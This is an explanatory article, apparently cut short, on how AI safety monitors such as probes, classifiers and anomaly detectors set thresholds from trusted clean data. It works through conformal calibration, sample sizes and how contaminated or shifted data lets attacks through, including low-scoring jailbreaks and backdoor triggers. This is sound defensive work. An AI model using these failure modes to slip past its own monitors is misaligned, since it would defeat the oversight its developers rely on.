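# How Much Trusted Clean Data Safety Monitors Need, and How They Fail Without It

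## What monitors use trusted data for

A safety monitor is a program that watches an AI system in use and raises an alarm when a request, an answer or an action looks harmful. Developers add monitors because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a harmful request that get past the model's training to refuse it. Most monitors compute a score for each case, higher for more suspicious ones, and raise an alarm when the score is above a set threshold. After an alarm, the system may refuse to answer, pass the case to a person or to a slower and better monitor, or hand the request to a less capable model.

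Developers usually build the score and choose the threshold using a trusted set, a collection of examples that someone has checked and found harmless, or merely assumes are harmless. Some papers call it a base set or a clean set. Some defences also use it to repair a model that has learned something bad.

### A million requests a day

A monitor's false-alarm rate (many papers write "false-positive rate") is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Its detection rate ("true-positive rate" or "recall") is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the company behind the assistant accepts a false-alarm rate of just 1%, the monitor will still flag about 10,000 of the 999,000 harmless requests every day. If it also catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests, a detection rate of 80%, only about 7% of its alarms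 are real.

If an alarm blocks the user, a developer may need to keep the alarm rate well below 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that a jailbreak defence from the AI developer Anthropic raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from the company's real traffic. On the invented assistant, that would mean 3,800 extra refusals a day. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for a later version, which would mean 500 flags a day on the same assistant. A monitor can flag far more traffic if its alarms only prompt a closer look. In one design from the second paper, a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and sends about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one.

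A false-alarm budget also needs a unit, such as alarms per step or per request. If the assistant is an agent that carries out each request in several steps, the monitor may have several chances to raise a false alarm on the same request. With ten steps and an independent 1% chance at each, about 9.6% of harmless requests set off at least one alarm, or about 96,000 a day. Gao (2026) does the same calculation in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* and finds that ten independent 5% chances produce a false-alarm rate of 40% per task.

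### Score, threshold, repair

The reference set contains the examples used to build the score. It often includes known harmful examples as well as trusted ones, so that the score can reflect the differences between them. Developers use a separate calibration set only to choose the threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) formalize this division in *Beyond AUROC*. Let s(x; R) be the score of a request x given a reference set R, C a calibration set of harmless requests, and α the false-alarm budget. The threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in C, the value that only a share α of them exceed. For the invented assistant, the company might score 1,000 harmless requests and set the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, so that ten of the requests, or 1%, score above it.

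The two sets have to be separate because a score tends to look better on the examples that shaped it than on new ones. If the company reused its reference examples for calibration, their scores would probably be too low, which would make the threshold too low and push the false-alarm rate on new requests above 1%. This calibration needs no harmful examples, since the false-alarm rate concerns only harmless requests. To measure the detection rate, however, the company needs requests it knows to be harmful.

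Changing a monitor's threshold has different effects from changing its score, and Anthropic did both with Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set its safety classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It accepted these false alarms, which it called a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful requests would slip by. In biology the company went further and launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost every query. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company fixed this with new reference data. Staff rewrote the rules that define harmless biology, produced new training examples from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology-related requests that the system diverted to a weaker model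 fell by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a detection rate.

Repair differs from the other uses because the trusted examples change the model itself. The target is usually a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image or a particular phrase. Ordinary testing does not expose it because the model behaves normally without the trigger. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes a common family of defences that needs clean images for both of its steps. First, the defender searches for a pattern that pushes the model towards one particular answer when pasted onto the clean images. If a pattern does this suspiciously well, it is probably the trigger or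 something close to it. The defender then pastes a pattern of this kind onto some of the clean images and trains the model further on the whole set, so that it "forgets" the link between trigger and answer.

### Which monitors need which data

Activation probes need a labelled reference set and a calibration set. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, which are the numbers each layer of the model produces for every word or piece of a word. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The linear probe that Tehabsim and colleagues tested learned its weights from 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, and its threshold came from a further 200 curated prompts or about 1,000 from real users.

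Probes are attractive because they use activations the model computes anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), whose findings informed the probes Google now runs in its Gemini models, also pairs a probe with a full language model. The probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and the language model decides the cases in between, so the pair needs two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues pick thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, so their calibration data, unlike set C above, must include attacks. No prompt appears in more than one of their training, calibration and test sets.

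Text classifiers read the words instead of the activations. Cunningham and colleagues built theirs by further training a language model on synthetic conversations, which other models had written to fit a list of rules about weapons-related content. Trusting this reference set means trusting the rules and the models that applied them. They then set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. That figure estimates the false-alarm rate well only if hardly any of those conversations seek help with weapons. This is plausible because the subject is so rare, but it would be less plausible for computer hacking, for example. A developer can also monitor text without a reference set, by giving a general language model written instructions and asking for a verdict. Kramár and colleagues use this kind of monitor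 as a comparison, and it has no threshold to adjust either. A developer would still want trusted examples to find out how often the verdict is wrong.

Anomaly detectors can work without harmful examples because they model normal behaviour and flag whatever departs from it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) records a model's activations on trusted prompts and fits detectors to their distribution. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead makes many small changes to the model's parameters and records how the model's error changes on each trusted example and on the new case. If the new case relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, the errors should rise and fall together, so the method treats a weak correlation as a sign of an anomaly.

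This approach suits dangers that nobody has seen yet, which is why researchers who worry about deceptive models have adopted it. It also depends entirely on the trusted set. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE* that a defence that has only clean data to work from must treat every deviation from that data as suspect, including harmless novelties.

Besides the repair methods, Zeng and colleagues list backdoor defences that look for tampered examples in a training set, defences that test whether a finished model has a backdoor, and training procedures that limit the damage bad examples can do. Many of these defences assume the defender has a set of clean data. Han and colleagues collected the sizes of these sets, which are 100 examples for some methods, 1,000 for several well-known ones, and a fifth of the training data for one method, or 10,000 pictures in a standard image collection.

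### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a monitor that scores every harmful case above every harmless one gets 1.

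Suppose a monitor gives five harmless requests scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and four harmful ones scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8. The harmful request scores higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, so the AUROC is 0.8. If the monitor flags scores above 4, it flags all four harmful requests and one of the five harmless ones, which gives a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the company tolerates no false alarms, the threshold has to go up to 9, and the detection rate drops to zero even though the AUROC is still 0.8.

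The same thing can happen to the assistant with a million requests. Suppose that 2% of the harmless requests come from specialists such as toxicologists and security engineers, whose everyday questions score higher than any harmful request, and that all other harmless requests score lower than every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.98, which most papers would report as a very good result. But a 1% budget allows only 10,000 false alarms a day, which puts the threshold among the specialists' questions, so the monitor catches nothing. It would need 20,000 false alarms a day to catch everything. By the same arithmetic, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 can have a detection rate of zero at a 1% budget. This can happen because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, while a company with a 1% budget uses only the rates from 0 to 1%.

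Real monitors are rarely so extreme, though Gao reports that one monitor for agents had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant for a 5% budget.

AUROC also doesn't show when a threshold is out of date. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but more harmless requests now score above the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their thresholds fixed while updating the underlying language model. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which for the invented assistant would mean going from about 10,000 false alarms a day to about 150,000. Yet the AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons.

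### How many, how clean, how similar

A company that wants to rely on a trusted set therefore has to find out how many examples it needs, how clean they must be, and how closely they must resemble the cases the monitor will check in deployment.

Sample size matters most in the tail of the score distribution. The top 1% of 1,000 harmless calibration requests contains only ten requests, and the top 1% of 100 contains only one, so a strict threshold depends on a few unusual examples. More harmless requests would show more precisely where the threshold belongs, but, as Gao notes, they would not make harmful cases score higher. They also would not help if they came from the wrong population.

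Contamination is the presence of harmful or tampered examples in a set that people assume to be clean. A similar problem occurs in medicine. Doctors check the liver by measuring an enzyme, alanine aminotransferase, in the blood and comparing the result with an "upper limit of normal", often the value that 95% of supposedly healthy people stay below. This is a threshold with a 5% false-alarm budget. Sick people in the "healthy" group push the threshold up, so the test misses people like them. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Upper Limits of Normal for Serum Alanine Aminotransferase Levels*, examined about 53,000 adults who came to a Chinese hospital for routine health checks. The 95% mark was 67.0 units per litre among all the men, but fell to 35.2 when the researchers excluded heavier drinkers, people with viral hepatitis or fatty liver, and others with known risk factors. A man with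 a reading of 50 would be normal by the first limit but abnormal by the second. Zheng and colleagues suspect that undiagnosed disease had inflated the older limits.

Han and colleagues regard the "assumed purity" of the clean set, rather than its size, as the main weakness of backdoor defences. Zeng and colleagues found that one detector failed when its clean set of 100 images contained a single tampered image.

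Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a monitor was built on and the cases it is used on. Many American hospitals run software that scores patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan turned these alerts off because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that a shift in the kinds of patients could explain the increase in alerts. Many of those patients were gravely ill, however, so some of the alerts may have been correct.

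An ordinary event, such as the start of the school year in September, could cause the same problem for the assistant. Suppose biology students begin to send 5% of its traffic, and a fifth of their harmless coursework questions score above the threshold. That would add 10,000 false alarms a day and roughly double the total, even though neither the monitor nor its threshold has changed. Recalibrating to fix this would require checked examples that include the students' requests, and nobody has checked any on the day the students arrive.

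Cleaning a trusted set can make it less like the deployment data. After Zheng and colleagues applied all their exclusions, only about one in six of the men who had come for a check-up remained, and they were slimmer and slightly younger than the full group. When the researchers applied the new limit to everyone, it flagged 33.8% of the men. Many of them presumably had the liver disease the test is meant to detect, but others may have been healthy men of a sort the cleaning had removed, and the blood test alone cannot distinguish the two.

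## How many clean examples a threshold needs

Suppose the company behind the assistant has finished its score and wants a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate at or below 1%. It needs a calibration set of n harmless requests. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that rank a new score among old ones, gives a minimum for n that doesn't depend on how the score works or whether it is any good.

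### The conformal p-value

The company first scores its n calibration requests. For a new request with score s, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1)

A small p means that few harmless requests score as high as the new one. If the company has 99 calibration requests and three of them score at least as high, p is 4/100. The monitor raises an alarm when p is no larger than the budget, α, so this request would trigger one under a 5% budget but not under a 1% budget. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to phishing filters and warns against reading p as the probability that an email is phishing, because p only describes how the email ranks among legitimate ones.

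The rule stays within its budget if the requests are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new request in with the calibration requests would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same harmless traffic meet this condition. Suppose the new request is harmless and no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. If it is the k-th highest, then k − 1 calibration scores are larger and p is k/(n + 1), so the monitor raises an alarm when k is at most (n + 1)α. Let ℓ be (n + 1)α rounded down to a whole number. The monitor raises an alarm for ℓ of the n + 1 equally likely ranks, so the probability of an alarm is ℓ/(n + 1), which is at most α.

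Ties can only lower the false-alarm rate, because the formula counts a calibration score equal to the new one as if it were larger. Without ties, rounding down lowers the rate by less than 1/(n + 1), so it lies between α − 1/(n + 1) and α. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) also note this range in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*.

The company can skip the p-values and set a threshold at the ℓ-th highest calibration score, since the two rules flag the same requests. With 1,000 calibration requests and a 1% budget, that is the tenth-highest score. The simple quantile would set the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, and a new harmless request would then have an 11 in 1,001 chance of scoring above it, which is slightly over budget. The difference is trivial here but grows as the calibration set shrinks.

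The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. It would hold even if the scores were random numbers, although that monitor would catch only about 1% of attacks. The proof does assume that the company finalized the scoring model before calibrating. Bista and colleagues therefore recommend that after every update to the scoring model, developers freeze the new model, then collect and score a fresh set of legitimate examples.

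The proof assumes exchangeability, which is hard to arrange in practice. Bista and colleagues point out that a security team's confirmed-legitimate emails are not a random sample of legitimate email, because they are the ones that a filter cleared, an analyst reviewed or a customer vouched for. The assumption also fails if the set contains harmful examples or the traffic changes after calibration.

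### The smallest set that can raise an alarm

The count in the formula cannot fall below zero, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). The monitor can raise an alarm only if this value is no larger than α, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. A 5% budget therefore requires at least 19 examples, a 1% budget 99, and a 0.1% budget 999. With 98 examples and a 1% budget, even a request that scores above the whole calibration set gets a p-value of 1/99, just over 1%, so the monitor stays within its budget by never raising an alarm.

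Bashari and colleagues give this as a reason for wanting large calibration sets when attacks are a small share of traffic. The assistant is such a case, with 1,000 harmful requests among a million. Suppose the company wants nine out of ten alarms to be real. Even if the monitor catches every harmful request, it can then raise only 111 false alarms a day, a rate of about 0.011%. At that rate, the company would need about 9,000 harmless examples before the monitor could raise any alarm.

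These minimums keep the false-alarm rate within budget only on average over all the calibration sets the company might draw, so the one set it does draw may give a threshold that exceeds the budget. With 99 requests and a 1% budget, the threshold is the highest of the 99 scores. If none of the 99 requests comes from the highest-scoring 2% of harmless traffic, the threshold lies below all of that 2%, and the true false-alarm rate is above 2%. Each request has a 0.98 chance of falling outside that 2%, so the chance that all 99 do is 0.98^99, or about 13.5%.

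More than one company in eight would thus get over twice the false alarms it had planned for, which for the invented assistant means more than 20,000 a day instead of 10,000. By the same calculation, about 37% of companies would exceed 1%. The average is still 1% because half of all companies would end up below 0.7%. A company that exceeds 1% uses the same threshold for every request, so its rate stays too high until it recalibrates.

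*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this situation with a company that buys an expensive set of clean examples and builds a detector on it. The standard guarantee describes how such detectors perform across many companies with different data, so the company learns very little from it about its own detector. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem in aircraft engineering, where engineers want a separate error estimate for each region of an aircraft, but computationally demanding simulations may cover a given region only sparsely. The paper proposes a probability statement about a single calibration set, which comes to match the standard guarantee as the set grows.

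### A guarantee for the set the company has

The company can ask for a threshold that keeps the true false-alarm rate within α in all but a share δ of possible calibration sets. With δ at 5%, it can be 95% confident in its own set. The most cautious choice is to put the threshold at the highest calibration score. The true rate then exceeds α only if all n examples miss the top α of harmless traffic, which happens with probability (1 − α)^n. Setting this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

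n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| False-alarm budget | Minimum for any alarm (budget met on average) | Minimum for 95% confidence | Minimum for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For 95% confidence, the number of clean examples needed is about three divided by the false-alarm budget. The company that wants nine out of ten alarms to be real would need about 27,000. Raising confidence to 99% takes about half as many examples again, while a budget ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

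The stronger guarantee also requires the examples to be independent draws, because the proof multiplies 0.98 by itself 99 times. Gao and Bates et al. both note that exchangeability alone is not enough for this kind of bound. Near-copies violate independence. If 299 examples are 30 requests in about ten paraphrases each, and the paraphrases of a request score almost the same, the highest of the 299 scores is in effect the highest of 30. The average false-alarm rate is then about 1 in 31, or 3.2%, instead of the 1 in 300 expected from 299 independent requests. For an agent, the independent unit is usually the whole task rather than a single step.

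### What more examples buy

To be 95% sure that its false-alarm rate stays below 1%, a company with exactly 299 clean examples uses a threshold whose false-alarm rate averages only 0.33%. The monitor then misses attacks that score just below this threshold. With more examples, the company could lower the threshold, bringing the average false-alarm rate closer to 1%, and catch more of these attacks with the same confidence.

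The calculation uses the share of harmless traffic that scores above each calibration score. If scores never tie, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original scores. A threshold at the r-th highest score has a true false-alarm rate equal to the r-th smallest of the n shares, which follows a Beta(r, n + 1 − r) distribution with mean r/(n + 1). Bates and colleagues use this result to describe how far the true rate can stray, and Gao uses it to choose r. The company takes the largest r for which the true rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. If no r qualifies, the company has too few examples and should not set a threshold.

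To keep the false-alarm rate within 1% with at least 95% confidence, a company with 299 clean examples has to use the highest score as the threshold. With 1,000 examples it can use the fifth-highest score, and the true false-alarm rate averages 0.50%. With 10,000 it can use the 84th-highest, and the average rises to 0.84%.

The standard conformal threshold, which lacks this safety margin, also becomes more dependable as the calibration set grows, but slowly. Bates and colleagues show that the spread of the true rate, relative to the budget, is roughly 1/√(nα), where nα is the expected number of calibration examples in the tail. With 1,000 examples and a 1% budget, nα is 10 and the spread is about 32% of the budget. The chance of more than doubling the budget drops from 13.5% to about 0.5%, but the true rate can still easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. Even with 1,600 examples, it has about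 a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) suggests that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. That figure assumes a target error rate of 10%, for which 1,000 examples usually keep the true rate between 8% and 12%. Safety monitors often have error budgets of 1% or 0.1%, and at those levels 1,000 examples control the true rate much less precisely relative to the budget.

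The company needs far more data if it wants to estimate its false-alarm rate with some precision as well as keep it below a limit. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives a planning rule of n ≈ 4/(r²p), where p is the target rate and r is now the acceptable relative error. The rule comes from the usual 95% interval for a proportion, which is about two standard errors either way. Estimating a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 harmless examples, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000, over twenty times the 2,995 in the table.

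Berlin, who works on security products at Cisco, also tried calibration on a public set of credit-card transactions, using 59,706 legitimate ones to set thresholds and 139,315 others to check them. At a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the observed rate was 0.1005%. At a target of 0.01%, 13 transactions set off an alarm, a rate of 0.0093%. That is close to the target, but 13 alarms are also compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.005% and 0.016%.

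### Several groups, several thresholds

The guarantee is also an average over kinds of request. In the earlier example, where the top-scoring 2% of harmless requests came from specialists, a monitor with a 1% budget would flag half of the specialists' requests. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a remedy, calibrating separately for each group, but each group then needs its own full set of examples. To hold false alarms among specialists to 1% with 95% confidence, the company needs 299 harmless specialist requests, and it would have to check about 15,000 randomly chosen harmless requests to find them. It also has to recognise specialists' requests as they arrive so that it can apply the right threshold.

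A company may also want several thresholds so that it can handle emails differently depending on how suspicious they look. Bista and colleagues clear an email automatically if its p-value is above 10%, send it to an analyst if the value is between 1% and 10%, escalate it to a specialist if it is between 0.5% and 1%, and block it if it is lower. Calibrating each threshold for 95% confidence does not give 95% confidence that all of them are right. Bates and colleagues solve this by raising every p-value so that, with a chosen confidence, the false-alarm rate stays within budget at every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, a p-value of 2.5% becomes about 3.8%, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.1% to 0.46%. This again loses some detections.

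The shared calibration set causes problems when a monitor pools evidence from many requests. The p-values all depend on the same set, so they tend to be too low together or too high together. Bates and colleagues studied this in Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values into one verdict on a whole batch. If the batch is entirely harmless and three times the size of the calibration set, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm about 20.5% of the time. The correlation between any two p-values is only 1/(n + 2), where n is the size of the calibration set, but the effect adds up over thousands of requests. Bates and colleagues derive a correction for it.

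### Scores with only ten values

Bista and colleagues tested the conformal threshold on about 40,000 public emails, with 2,000 legitimate ones for calibration and a 1% false-alarm budget. They compared it with a threshold tuned in the ordinary way on a separate validation set. The choice of threshold made little difference for BERT, a small language model they had trained to spot phishing and spam. The false-alarm rate was 0.8% with the ordinary threshold and 0.6% with the conformal one, and both caught more than 99% of bad emails.

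The gap was larger for two general chatbot models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which the researchers asked for a probability as the score. Claude gave only 11 different scores, and GPT-4o only ten. A threshold cannot separate emails with the same score, so it flags or clears them all together. With the ordinary threshold, Claude's false-alarm rate was 4.0%, four times the budget. Conformal calibration lowered it to 0.8%, but also lowered the detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the false-alarm rate fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, but the detection rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which the researchers consider too low to deploy.

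More calibration emails would hardly have helped GPT-4o, because its scores were so coarse that every threshold flagged either too many emails or too few. Letting its answers vary and averaging three per email raised the number of distinct scores to 105. With these finer scores, the detection rate recovered to 73.2%, with false alarms at 0.5%.

### Monitoring an answer as it appears

A monitor that checks a model's answer while the model is still writing has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) handles this with conformal risk control, which extends the p-value argument to other kinds of error. A second model, the verifier, gives the answer a safety score at every step, where lower scores are more suspicious. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. The paper counts one false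 alarm for each safe answer that sets off an alarm at any step, which amounts to judging each answer by its lowest score.

Let R̂(λ) be the share of n safe calibration answers that would set off an alarm at threshold λ, and ε the budget. A higher λ catches more unsafe answers but also flags more safe ones. Conformal risk control therefore picks

the largest λ for which n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

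The extra 1/(n + 1) accounts for the new answer. If the developer could include that answer in the calibration set, exchangeability would make its expected loss equal to the average over all n + 1 answers. Its loss is unknown, so the formula uses the worst possible value, 1. When k calibration answers set off an alarm, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε, the same as for the conformal p-value. With 99 answers and ε = 1%, k must be zero. The method also works for losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful sentences that a monitor misses, as long as the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold rises.

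This guarantee is an average over calibration sets, with the weakness already described. The high-probability version replaces the observed rate with an upper confidence bound U(λ, n, δ), a number that the true false-alarm rate stays below with probability at least 1 − δ, and picks

the largest λ for which U(λ, n, δ) ≤ ε

When no calibration answer sets off an alarm, Schirmer and colleagues' version of the bound reduces to (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, so the same minimums of 59, 299 and 2,995 safe answers apply.

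In one experiment, Schirmer and colleagues monitored two language models solving mathematics problems and counted wrong solutions as unsafe. In two others, they looked for harmful answers. They compared the two simple thresholds with e-valuators, more elaborate monitors that train a separate statistical model for each step. The simple thresholds kept false alarms within budget throughout, while one type of e-valuator exceeded it on one of the mathematics models at budgets of 5% and 10%. The threshold with the average guarantee was less cautious than the one with the high-probability guarantee and caught more errors. On mathematics, the e-valuators caught more wrong solutions than the simple thresholds, but much later than the simple thresholds, which flagged the ones they caught about halfway through.

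The verifier mattered more than the choice of guarantee. The detection rate was close to 100% on one set of harmful answers, where the verifier had been trained for that task, but stayed below 80% on conversations in which people had deliberately attacked a chatbot, where the verifier was a general-purpose safety classifier. When the researchers replaced the mathematics verifier with the model's own word probabilities, which require no extra computation, detection at a 30% budget fell from over 90% to about 50%. A 30% budget is far looser than a developer could allow for a monitor that blocks users, so these results are a poor guide to performance at 1% or 0.1%.

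### Fifteen documents or twenty-five

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) directly measured what happens as a calibration set grows. Its system highlights sentences in medical records that look important but seem to be missing from a language model's summary, so that a clinician can review them. The goal is to miss no more than 15% of the true omissions, on average per document, with 95% confidence.

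The system highlights a sentence only if its importance and its apparent absence each pass a threshold. Bedi and colleagues order 441 pairs of thresholds in advance, from the most permissive, which highlights everything, to the strictest. They test the pairs in that order, stop at the first one they cannot certify, and use the certified pair that highlights the fewest sentences. With a budget of 15%, the formula in the table above gives a p-value of 0.85^n for the best possible result on n documents, which is that no omission is missed. The p-value must be at most 0.05, so certification takes at least 19 documents.

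They then drew random calibration sets of 15, 25, 50, 75 and 100 documents, 20 times for each size. With 15 documents they could certify nothing, since 0.85^15 is about 0.087, and the system fell back on highlighting every sentence. With 25 they could certify a pair every time. On transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients, the number of highlighted sentences per document fell from 51 with 15 calibration documents to 34 with 25, 22 with 50 and 17 with 75. On long hospital records it fell from 358 with 15 calibration documents to 249 with 100. The average share of missed omissions rose as the highlighting became more selective, but stayed well below 15% at every size.

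Once a set is large enough to certify anything, its size mainly affects efficiency. The method uses a wider margin when there are fewer examples, so the guarantee holds for 25 documents as well as for 100. In Bedi and colleagues' system, a wider margin means clinicians spend more time reading. In a monitor with a false-alarm budget, it means fewer detections. The monitor's fallback is also less safe, because with too few examples it raises no alarms at all.

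GPT-5 labelled the calibration documents, so the certificate covers omissions as GPT-5 defined them. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the conversations, the share of missed omissions was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's.

### Certifying the miss rate

Bedi and colleagues limited missed errors, so they needed documents with labelled errors. The sample sizes for the assistant concern false alarms, so they count only harmless requests. To certify with 95% confidence that its monitor misses no more than 5% of harmful requests, a company needs at least 59 independent harmful requests, and the monitor has to catch all of them. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299. Schirmer and colleagues give the corresponding formulas, in which n becomes the number of unsafe calibration answers and the developer picks the smallest λ that meets the limit instead of the largest.

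*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) includes a small experiment that varies the number of examples used to set a monitor's threshold. The monitor looks for claims that the cited source does not support, and its threshold is set using known unsupported claims, with a target of catching 90%. With 25 such claims, a threshold at the simple quantile caught only 84.8% on average over 1,000 random splits, while the conformal threshold caught 92.2%. With 200 claims, the two were almost equal, at 89.6% and 90.1%.

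Harmful examples are much harder to collect than harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the company would have to check about 59,000 random requests to find 59 harmful ones. Even with enough examples of both kinds, it could still find that no threshold meets its limits on both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. When Schirmer and colleagues held the miss rate low, the false-alarm rate was correspondingly high. Only a better score can improve that trade-off.

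Exchangeability is also less plausible for attacks than for ordinary traffic. Berlin observes that in security work malicious inputs change quickly while harmless ones stay comparatively stable, and so calibrates on harmless data alone. The company could write its own attacks or hire people to do so, but a miss rate it certifies on those examples holds for real attackers only if they attack in the same way.

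## What bad examples do to a calibrated threshold

The sample sizes above assume that every request in the calibration set is harmless, but a company that draws the set from real traffic can rarely be sure of that. For the invented assistant, where one request in 1,000 is harmful, an unchecked random sample of 1,000 contains about one harmful request. A sample taken during a wave of attacks could contain dozens. Reviewers would remove most of them but could miss some.

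Bashari and colleagues found that the remaining bad examples raise the threshold, because a good monitor gives them high scores. Sick people in a "healthy" group raise the normal limit for the liver test in the same way. The false-alarm rate then falls below the allowed level, and the monitor misses attacks it would have caught with a clean set.

### Fifteen of the top twenty scores

Suppose the 1,000 calibration requests include 50 harmful ones that nobody noticed, and the false-alarm budget is 2%. The conformal threshold is the 20th-highest score. If 15 of the top 20 scores belong to harmful requests, only five of the 950 harmless requests score that high, so the real false-alarm rate is about 0.5%. The assistant would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day instead of the 20,000 the company had allowed.

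The general result comes from the same kind of counting. Let n₀ be the number of harmless calibration requests, n₁ the number of harmful ones and n the total. A new harmless request is equally likely to take any rank among the n₀ + 1 harmless requests, itself included. At most α(n + 1) of all n + 1 scores can lie above the threshold, and harmful requests account for some of these. The rest, divided by n₀ + 1, gives a ceiling on the false-alarm rate. Bashari and colleagues state it in their Lemma 2.2 as

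P(false alarm) ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − E[F̂₁(Q̂)])

Here F̂₁(Q̂) is the share of harmful calibration requests that score at or below the threshold Q̂, and E is the average over possible calibration sets. In the example this share is 35 out of 50, or 0.7, so the formula gives 2% − (50/951) × 28%, or 0.53%.

Contamination makes the monitor too cautious whenever the expression in the outer brackets is positive. With a 2% budget, it is positive when, on average, more than 2% of the harmful calibration requests score above the threshold. Random scores would put about 2% of them there, so the monitor only has to be slightly better than chance at giving harmful requests its highest scores.

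How much detection the company loses depends largely on whether the contamination exceeds the budget. Suppose the monitor's scores rank every harmful request above every harmless one. With 50 harmful requests in the set, the 20th-highest score belongs to one of them. A new harmful request of the same kind has a 20 in 51 chance of scoring above it, so the monitor catches 39% of attacks instead of all of them. With ten harmful requests in the set, the 20th-highest score would belong to a harmless request, and the monitor would still catch every attack.

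A strict false-alarm budget therefore requires a very clean calibration set. For nine out of ten alarms to be real, the assistant's false-alarm rate could be at most 0.011%, about a ninth of the share of harmful requests in its traffic. If the company calibrated on 9,000 unchecked requests, about nine would be harmful, and the threshold would be the highest score in the set. Even a monitor that scored every harmful request above every harmless one would then catch only about one attack in ten, because a new attack would have to outscore all nine.

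Nobody would notice this from the false alarms, which become rarer. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes the method as one that "fails safe" in this way, because physicists mainly want to avoid announcing a particle that does not exist. But a safety monitor that fails in this direction lets attacks through. According to the paper, the result may not hold if contamination also enters the data that trained the score.

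### When the bad examples score low

The condition in the lemma fails if the hidden harmful requests mostly score low, as blandly worded jailbreaks might. The threshold is then too low, and the false-alarm rate slightly exceeds its target. If all 50 harmful requests scored below the threshold, the top 20 scores would all belong to harmless requests, and the false-alarm rate would be about 20 in 951, or 2.1%. In general, a share ε of low-scoring contamination raises the rate from α to at most about α/(1 − ε), so about half the set would have to be harmful to double the rate. This assumes that the harmless requests in the set are still a random sample. Someone who could choose which harmless requests to leave out could raise the rate further.

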